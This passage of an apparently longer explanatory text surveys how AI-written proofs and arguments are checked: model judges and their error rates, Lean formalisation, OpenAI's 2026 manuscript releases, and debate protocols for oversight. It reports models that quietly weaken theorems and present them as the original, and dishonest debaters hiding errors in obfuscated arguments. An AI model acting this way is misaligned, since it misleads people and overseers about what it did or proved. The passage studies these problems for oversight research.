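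A checker can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, so developers test whether it finds the right step. ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, asks the checker for the first wrong step, or for a statement that there isn't one. Only the first error counts, because later steps may follow correctly from a wrong result, and it is then unclear whether to call them wrong. The score is

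$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

where $a_e$ is the share of flawed solutions for which the checker names the exact step, and $a_c$ is the share of error-free solutions that it passes. A checker that scores 60% on flawed solutions and 90% on error-free ones gets 72%. One that passes everything gets 0, although it would be right half of the time on a set in which half of the solutions are flawed.

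Checking steps one by one doesn't always work better than reading the whole proof. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had a model divide proofs into steps, judge each step separately, and accept a proof only if every step passed. A larger share of the accepted proofs were correct, but the model rejected so many correct proofs that its overall accuracy fell. Under such a rule, even a checker that wrongly rejects only 2% of good steps, independently of one another, has just a 55% chance of accepting a sound proof of thirty steps.

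A step-level checker also scores only the steps that are written down, and models are poor at spotting omissions unless they are told to look for them. In the First Proof attempt at smoothing a surface, the flaw was a missing step, so a checker could reasonably have scored every written step near 1.

### Grading the whole argument

A model acting as a judge reads the problem and the complete solution, then gives a verdict or a grade. Developers sometimes also give it a correct solution and a marking scheme, or run it several times and take the most common result.

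Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested model judges on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition with six proof problems that graders mark from 0 to 7. The researchers started from correct solutions and planted subtle errors, such as the use of a lemma without justification, that should cost a chosen number of points. This gave them 48 solutions. They measured how well two graders agree with quadratic weighted kappa:

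$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{49}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one grader gives $i$ points and the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. A disagreement of one point has a weight of 1/49, and one of seven points has a weight of 1. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

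Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, higher than any model's agreement with the experts. The study covered 20 models, 14 of them in the main comparison. None reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached only 0.53. Most real uses are closer to this second condition, since there is no marking scheme for a new theorem or a chatbot's advice.

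Three of the four models examined most closely graded too generously, even after a majority vote over 16 attempts. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 2.2. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.6 too few, and its grades agreed best with the experts'. The test covered only 48 solutions to six problems, however, and errors that people plant may be easier or harder to find than errors that models make on their own. The experts agreed with each other on the exact grade only 58% of the time.

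Ospanov and colleagues also tried to improve the judges. In one test, a step-level checker chose one of a judge's 16 gradings. This beat a majority vote in only two of eight combinations of checker and judge, once by just 0.01. Both checkers were small models normally used to score solutions, so gradings may have been unfamiliar input. A method that worked better has the model write a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7, then rate how fair the defences are, with more ratings for the grades that look most promising. Compared with a majority vote using an earlier grading prompt, this method raised agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro but left it at 0.66 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The method needs a correct solution to compare with.

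Model judges also pass many flawed proofs at university level. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 problems. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, and the experts passed 67.7%. Seven model judges graded the same proofs. The table shows the judges that did best and worst on flawed proofs, and the judge that rejected the largest share of correct ones. Two of the rejection rates for correct proofs are calculated from the other published rates.

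| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

GPT-5.2 Pro's overall pass rate is close to the experts' only because its two kinds of mistake, passing flawed proofs and failing sound ones, partly cancel out. Some of the flawed proofs it passed were otherwise decent. Many of the proofs that failed were near misses that scored 0.75, meaning they had a sensible structure but a few subtle, fatal gaps, and such proofs most need a careful judge.

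Telling judges to be stricter would not fix their grading errors, because several were too generous in combinatorics but too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept proofs that skip routine steps. Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, but the experts had not graded with that rubric, so closer agreement was not guaranteed.

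### What judges respond to

A judge can do well on a benchmark without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this with the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of model-written proofs that people have labelled correct or incorrect. They wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", accepts it if the text contains a line of three dashes, and rejects everything else. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs often separate sections with dashes.

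To rule out such shortcuts, the researchers built a second test from problems with a numerical answer. For each problem, they included equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so a judge could not tell which were right from the topic or the author's style. They then trained a judge with reinforcement learning to agree with human verdicts on proofs. On competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On the balanced test, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose from 60% to 63%, which could be noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training mostly taught the judge to accept fewer proofs and to recognise superficial signs of a bad one, such as missing justifications. This is useful only until the model writing the proofs learns to avoid those signs.

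Judges can also share the blind spots of the model they are judging. Henkel (2025), in *The Mathematician's Assistant*, reproduces results from the Open Proof Corpus for four models that graded their own and one another's proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini were each least accurate on their own proofs. For instance, o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly and at least 85% of the proofs by each of the other models. Henkel considers this a consistent pattern, but the fourth judge, a Qwen model, was most accurate on its own proofs.

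The best of these judges scored 85.4% on the whole corpus, close to the 90.4% for people, but that average includes many easy cases. Mahdavi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a harder set of 48 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker OpenAI model, at the fifth and sixth problems of the 2025 olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Including a correct solution in the prompt did not fix this, and neither did taking a majority vote over five readings. Stronger models released since then may accept fewer flawed attempts, but Ospanov and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that the difficulty remains.

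### Why most accepted proofs can be wrong

Seven out of 48 is about 15%. Whether that is low enough for a judge depends on how many of the proofs are correct to begin with. Suppose a model tries 2,000 hard problems and gets 5% of them right, and a judge then accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 15% of the flawed ones.

| | Proofs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 90 |
| Flawed | 1,900 | 285 |
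| Total | 2,000 | 375 |

Only 90 of the 375 accepted proofs are correct, or 24%. In general, if $b$ is the share of proofs that are correct, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the flawed ones, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}.$$

If the same judge checked proofs from a model that is right half of the time, 86% of the accepted proofs would be correct. So a judge that works well on ordinary homework can be nearly useless on open problems, even with the same error rates. For example, about 83% of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro accepted from Gonzalez and colleagues' collection were correct. If only 5% of the proofs in the collection had been correct and its error rates had stayed the same, that figure would have been 11%.

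One judge that Mahdavi and colleagues tested checked competition proofs, few of which were correct. It accepted 99.96% of the correct proofs, but only 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct, close to the 24% in the example. With a stricter prompt, the same model accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

When few proofs are correct, a judge must reject nearly all the flawed ones for its acceptances to be reliable. In the example, for 90% of accepted proofs to be correct, the judge could accept only about one flawed proof in 190. Taking a majority vote over several readings would help if the judge made different mistakes each time. A judge that accepts 15% of flawed proofs on each reading would then accept fewer than 3% by a majority of five, or one or two of the 48 flawed proofs that GPT-5 read. But voting did not help GPT-5, which suggests that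 it accepted the same flawed proofs each time.

Developers can get better results by splitting up the checker's work. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attempts research problems and checks its own proofs before a person sees them. The checker reads only the problem and the finished proof, not the prover's reasoning, because the researchers had found that a model which remembers its own reasoning tends to approve it. The checker first compares the problem statement word by word with the original, looks for missing parts and verifies the citations. A second check then goes through the mathematics step by step. The system also makes the prover mark the hardest step, since models tend to explain easy steps at length and cover the hard one with a phrase like "it is straightforward to verify".

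With GPT-5.5 as both prover and checker, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. That is a far better record than the base-rate example would suggest, but the sample is small. Even if the 17 were independent, the true share of wrong proofs among those the system accepts could be as high as 16%, and they were not fully independent, because the system solved only five research projects. The result also doesn't show how many correct proofs the checker rejected among the other 197, though missing a correct proof may matter less than accepting a wrong one to someone who has to read whatever the system accepts.

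### Explanations that change the verdict

A judge that reads an argument can also be too easily persuaded by it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models that read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The questions were about medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to report things that aren't there. Of the 180 answers, 84 were right and 96 were wrong. The judges saw every answer once without an explanation and once with an ordinary explanation that another model had written to justify it.

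| | Answer alone | With ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The explanations made judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The judges did not become clearly worse at telling the two apart, as measured by signal detection theory, but their threshold for accepting an answer fell. Their accuracy therefore fell by less than two points, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would see almost nothing wrong. However, the explanations made the judges overestimate the share of right answers by more. Only 47% of the answers were right, but the judges accepted about two-thirds of all answers without explanations and 78% with them.

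Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as ordinary ones. The effect apparently depended on whether the text supported the particular answer. Generic text that only resembled an explanation made judges slightly less accepting, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much less accepting. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept that answer in well over a third of cases.

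The effect varied between models. After reading an explanation, the eight open models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers, and four of the six commercial ones rejected about 4 to 8 points fewer. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more. So the weakness isn't inevitable, but a developer would have to test a particular judge to know whether it has it. Even with no explanation to mislead them, the judges rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than random guessing.

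A judge that assesses reasoning needs to see the explanation, but it can also be shown a competing argument. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models gave up their own answer more readily when a user objected with detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. The same models were less likely to pick the objection when they had to choose between the two answers side by side. Those models are now old, and the advantage of comparison is less clear when selecting proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither comparing proofs in pairs nor scoring them one at a time was consistently better at finding the best proof. Comparison also produces a winner when both proofs are flawed.

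### Formal proof

To use a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language. A small program at Lean's core then checks that each inference follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and theorems that it has already checked. If a step is missing, the check fails, no matter how long the proof is or how confidently it is worded. But Lean lets authors use placeholders for unfinished parts of a proof and add their own axioms, so a reader should confirm that the finished code contains no placeholders or suspicious axioms.

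Checking proofs in Lean removes the base-rate problem for the formal statement. If 5% of the proofs are correct, Lean will accept about 5%, and nobody has to search the accepted proofs for flawed ones.

Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement being proved matches what its author meant. For example, it is false that $a - b$ is at least 0 for all natural numbers $a$ and $b$, since $3 - 5$ is $-2$. Lean nevertheless accepts a proof of this if the statement is written in the most obvious way, because Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at 0, so $3 - 5$ equals 0. The proof is valid, but it is about a different kind of subtraction. The author of a statement might also leave out a case, or add a condition that nothing satisfies, from which any conclusion follows.

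An and colleagues saw models make a theorem easier to prove by strengthening an assumption, weakening a conclusion or proving only a special case, then present the result as the original theorem. The resulting proof could be entirely correct, so Lean would accept it, and only someone who compared the statement with the original question would notice the change. For a famous problem, that means reading about a page of definitions, which is much less work than reading the proof but still takes a person who knows what the definitions should be.

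A formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the company said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the formal check supports the theorem but not the argument in the paper, which mathematicians have been trying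 to learn from.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model on 372 groups of problems, and mathematicians have been checking them since. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is for computers to find approximate solutions to certain problems.

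OpenAI published a small selection of results from thousands of attempts, so their reliability depends heavily on how well it separated correct proofs from flawed ones. It did this partly through formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. An OpenAI representative said that about 50% of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The company said from the start that results without a formalisation might contain errors.

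The first errors came to light within a day, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. This is a typical case of partly correct but unsound reasoning. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and updating a citation.

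OpenAI says its own audit found the wrong sign, while Infobae's later article, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The difference matters for judging the company's checks, because if its audit found the error within a day of publication, the same audit could presumably have found it before publication.

The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) can't be used to estimate the error rate, because nobody has carefully read all the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean check. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate the base rate.

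Checking has been slow because it takes specialists. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. He said it would take the community time to accept the results. Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Mathematicians could then have started by working out what the theorem statements mean, without checking the proofs line by line.

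The writing makes the proofs harder to check. An unreadable proof may still be correct, but a reader who can't follow it can't find any flaw in it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

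The obvious way to sort hundreds of such manuscripts would be to have a model judge them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an informal attempt in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Without an expert or a formal proof, nobody can tell whether that verdict is correct or a weaker model failed to follow a stronger one's proof.

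OpenAI had acknowledged this difficulty months earlier, writing in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. One of the October results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, was still awaiting that review in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose own work the result has simplified, said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof even then, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* article.

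In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory that underlies particle physics. This time, a committee of five physicists is checking the 1,147-page proof before publication and will withhold it until they are convinced that it is correct. This spares other mathematicians from reading a proof that may be wrong, but it also prevents anyone outside the committee from looking for errors.

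## Helping people judge reasoning they could not check alone

Most people who read an AI system's reasoning have only a few minutes and some knowledge of the subject to check it with, and no formal proof or panel of experts to help. Designers can make checking easier or prompt readers to do more of it. When the reasoning draws on far more knowledge than the reader has, researchers also use other models to criticise it, argue against it or rewrite it in a form that is easier to check.

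### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that most experiments had not found that explanations reduce over-reliance, even though a reader who sees bad reasons should doubt the answer. They suggest this was because checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much work as doing the task. If a model explains its answer to a question about a passage, for example, the reader has to read the passage to check the explanation, and could then answer the question without the model's help.

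On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and follow the system when checking isn't worth it. A simplified version is that checking pays when

$$e \times d \times b > c$$

where $e$ is the chance that the system is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would catch and correct the error, $b$ is the value of correcting it, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a tax assistant is wrong one time in five, and each error costs $200. A check that catches every error is worth $40 per answer, and one that catches 40% of them is worth $16. If checking takes $20 of someone's time, the first check is worth making and the second isn't. A hidden gap in an argument can therefore discourage people from checking at all, if they realise how likely they are to miss it.

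Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four exits, and only one connected to the start. A simulated AI system recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted line showing the system's path. When the recommended exit was wrong, the line went through a wall.

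In 10 by 10 mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong recommendations. It had no clear effect in 25 by 25 mazes either, though the researchers had expected it to help there. It did help in 50 by 50 mazes, where finding the way out is tedious but checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is fairly quick.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the same path as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right, up". The list contained everything they needed to find the crossed wall, but it did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong recommendation, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong recommendations when a right answer earned them $0.50 than when it earned $0.01.

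In the last experiment, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a list of moves. People valued explanations most when they saved the most work, as the account predicts.

A chatbot's argument is more like the list of moves than the highlighted line, because a reader has to work through it and compare it with something else. Errors were also unusually easy to find in the mazes. Every explanation of a wrong answer showed exactly where the system went wrong by crossing a wall, whereas a missing premise leaves no visible mark in an argument. The experiments support explanations that make errors easy to spot, such as a quotation next to the claim it supports or a calculation with its inputs listed, but they give little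 support to adding a few paragraphs of reasons.

### Deciding first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the system's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested prompts that do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions, in a task that involved judging photographs of food. A designer might ask people to make their own decision first, or make them wait before the explanation appears. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the prompts made people accept fewer wrong suggestions than explanations alone did, but also fewer right ones. People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for a company that wants them to keep using its product.

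Deciding on an answer first doesn't make people immune to an AI assistant's persuasion. Jones and colleagues' participants all answered before discussing the question with an assistant, and an assistant with a perfect record still talked most of them out of correct answers they were confident in. The study had no group that skipped the first answer, so we can't tell whether deciding first protected some of the others.

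A designer can also turn an explanation into a question. In the screening example, a system could tell the reader that five-year survival rises whenever doctors diagnose a cancer earlier, or it could ask, "Would five-year survival rise if doctors found the cancer earlier but nobody lived longer?" In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues tested both approaches on 204 people, who judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. People given questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people given explanations or no help.

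The system in that experiment was always right, so its questions always pointed to a real consideration. A system that has missed the flaw can't generate a question about it, and a question such as "Isn't it reassuring that survival rose?" would mislead the reader. Questions may make readers do more of the reasoning themselves, but the system still determines what they reason about.

### Help that depends on the system being right

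In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help for people answering questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence. They chose these questions from a set of 1,886 that the model and more than 420 people had already answered. The set came from nine existing datasets on science, general facts, long documents and the detection of deception.

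In the first kind, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% on the 122 questions used for testing, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's answer was right (p = 0.006) and 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.213). Weighting each gain by its share of the questions gives

$$0.377 \times 17.4 + 0.623 \times 5.3 \approx 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9 \text{ points},$$

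so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the minority of questions that the model had got right.

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of over-reliance, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Accuracy didn't fall on the questions the model got wrong, though it didn't reliably improve either. A significant gain on one set of questions and a non-significant gain on another also don't establish that the two gains differ. But the researchers' reading of individual answers does point to over-reliance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, and on tedious questions they used the suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them.

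In the second kind of help, the model divided each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. It answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to people, and then combined all the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on questions that needed a web search, but lowered it by 41.7 points on a set of hard science questions. The 122 questions were spread over eight datasets, so each figure depends on only a handful of answers.

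Dividing the question into smaller ones didn't help people detect deception at all. When the task was to decide whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model wrote smaller questions about the conversation's topic. People might get several questions about gardening advice and none about whether the system giving it was hiding something. Even correct answers to these questions could be useless for judging the system's behavior.

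An organisation could also leave most questions to the model and send people only those they are likely to answer better. Across all test questions in the routing experiment, the model was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect choices between them would have reached 77.8%. Choosing by confidence reached only 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence did not predict its accuracy.

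These participants were not experts, and a physicist would presumably have helped more with the physics questions. But the result shows fairly well why oversight is difficult. Even when people know something the model doesn't, they may never see the question where that knowledge would help.

### Critics and debates

A person who can't find a flaw may still recognise one that somebody else points out. A critique model is a language model that reads another model's output and describes what is wrong with it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. Making the models larger improved their critiques more than their summaries.

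Criticism can also undo the effects of a misleading argument, as it did when Costello and colleagues had a second model correct the case for a conspiracy theory. Criticism is harder when the flaw is an omission, because a critic that looks for missing premises also flags many sound arguments. Park and colleagues found this with their model judge. A person relying on such a critic would have to decide which of its criticisms mattered, which is much the same task as judging the argument alone.

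Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue for different answers and can reply to each other, and each earns a reward if the judge decides in its favour. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole subject, because the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns something the judge can check.

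*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. One model writes the change, and a second model claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function line by line. The second replies that one line calls a library function that behaves differently from how the first described it. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one the company runs. The judge now only has to check which version the company runs.

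Tests of debate with human judges have had mixed results. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises several. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates between people didn't make judges with limited time more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that models optimised only to persuade could help non-expert people and weaker models answer questions.

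Most of these experiments used questions about fictional stories, and debaters supported their answers mainly with quotations from the text. Such debates test whether a judge can choose between two people who have more information than the judge. The overseer of an advanced model has a different problem, because the model may be better at reasoning than the overseer, and looking up a quotation cannot settle a dispute about reasoning.

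Arguments on both sides can also help without a live debate. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on reporting illegal posts, they helped people avoid provisions that were close but wrong. But the right provision was on the list and the argument for it was short, whereas a long argument gives a dishonest debater more places to hide a flaw.

### An error that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they ran with human debaters and judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and fixed some of them. For instance, a debater could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning later, depending on what the opponent said, so Barnes and Christiano let the opponent cross-examine. But a dishonest debater could also often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, and they had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments."

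Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers, and a small number shows how it works. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 9,991 is prime. In fact it is 97 × 103. If a number below 10,000 isn't prime, it must have a factor between 2 and 99, so the debater divides those numbers into ten ranges and makes ten claims:

- No number from 2 to 9 divides 9,991.
- No number from 10 to 19 divides it.
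- The remaining eight claims continue in the same way, up to the range from 90 to 99.

The argument is valid, since 9,991 would be prime if all ten claims were true. Nine of them are true, but the last is false because 9,991 is divisible by 97.

The honest debater now chooses a claim to dispute. The dishonest debater divides the range it covers into smaller ones and defends a claim about each. They repeat this until the judge can settle the dispute by checking a single division. If the honest debater chooses the range from 40 to 49, the judge may end up checking whether 41 divides 9,991, and the dishonest debater wins because it doesn't.

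Anyone can find 97 by trying every number up to 99. But if the number is the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each, nobody knows a practical way to find them, and widely used encryption depends on this. Quick tests can still show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that one of the ten claims is false without knowing which. With ten ranges in each round, narrowing the search to a single number takes about 300 rounds, and someone who guesses in every round has one chance in $10^{300}$ of ending at the factor.

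The judge would see the same kind of debate about 9,973, which really is prime. The debater would again make ten claims about ranges, the opponent would choose one, and the judge would find that 41 doesn't divide the number. Nothing the judge checks distinguishes the sound argument from the unsound one. It wouldn't help to let the honest debater win by saying that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

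With prime numbers, the honest debater could show the judge the result of the quick test, if the rules allowed it. Many questions have no such shortcut. An engineer may be sure from experience that a long safety analysis is wrong but unable to find the wrong assumption. Barnes and Christiano's debaters were people, so a dishonest debater doesn't need superhuman ability to exploit the difficulty of finding a flaw. A more capable model could presumably write longer arguments with better-hidden flaws, although a more capable opponent would also be better at finding them.

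### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this problem by changing the second debater's task. In their protocol, a *prover* makes the argument and an *estimator* judges how likely each part is to be true. The prover then has to show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong, rather than the estimator having to find the error.

For 9,991, the debate would go roughly as follows:

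1. The prover claims that the number is prime. The estimator knows from the quick test that it isn't, and gives the claim a probability of 0.
2. The prover makes its ten claims about ranges. The estimator replies that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim is therefore 90% likely to be true, although all ten can't be true together.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether 90% is too high or too low.
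4. The prover divides the chosen range again, and the estimator gives new probabilities. In the last round, human judgement settles whether the final claim is true.

The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error. Leaving out the weights on different rounds, its payoff is

$$a\,(t - p)$$

where $p$ is the estimator's probability, $t$ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't, and $a$ is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it accepted the probability. In earlier rounds, the protocol has no human verdict to use for $t$, so it draws one at random from the estimator's next set of probabilities. This also catches an estimator that contradicts itself from one round to the next.

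Suppose the prover picks one of the ten claims at random and says that 90% is too low. It has a nine in ten chance of picking a true claim and earning 0.1, and a one in ten chance of picking the false one and losing 0.9:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Answering "too high" also brings no reward on average. The prover can gain only if it can locate the error better than the estimator, and in an obfuscated argument it can't. It also gets an initial reward for agreeing with the estimator about the main question, so it would have received more reward by answering that 9,991 isn't prime.

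The rewards grow each round to protect an honest prover, because a dishonest estimator could give bad probabilities for several rounds and then switch to good ones. The prover's reward for exposing the switch must cover all its earlier losses.

### What the protocol assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under two assumptions. One is that the prover could answer every part of its own argument correctly if asked. The other is that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

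$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

and a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument.

If two-thirds of published studies support a certain drug, a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to switch sides to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most an 8% chance of changing, no matter how many studies there are. In an argument with twenty steps that must all hold, $\rho$ is 20, and a 2% doubt about each step allows up to a 40% chance of failure. That 40% is the sum of the steps' uncertainties, which is Adams's bound on the uncertainty of a valid argument.

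Long proofs are therefore poorly suited to this protocol, because one wrong step can invalidate them. The argument from ranges would fail even for 9,973, which is prime, if the prover had no other argument for it. An estimator that can't tell a sound argument of this kind from an unsound one will give both a low probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then errs toward rejecting arguments. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

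The protection against a dishonest prover requires neither assumption. The researchers show that, for any prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average gains from dishonesty close to zero. But they prove only that such an estimator exists. Their procedure for constructing it needs the true answers, so nobody could use it on questions whose answers are unknown. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good.

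"Comparable" also depends on keeping the number of claims per round small. The upper bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims, which is about a billion for ten claims, though a trained model might need far less. The protocol could, however, greatly reduce training. With ten claims per round and five rounds, an opponent that picks claims at random finds a single error about once in 100,000 debates. For an argument with $\rho = 4$, a useful training signal takes on the order of $4^5$, or about 1,000, debates.

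The paper is theoretical and has no experiments with language models. Its guarantees hold on average, so a judge could still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. They also rely on people judging the final claims correctly, and people's consistent mistakes would become part of the training. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three of the researchers later found and corrected the error.

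### Writing solutions that a weaker model can check

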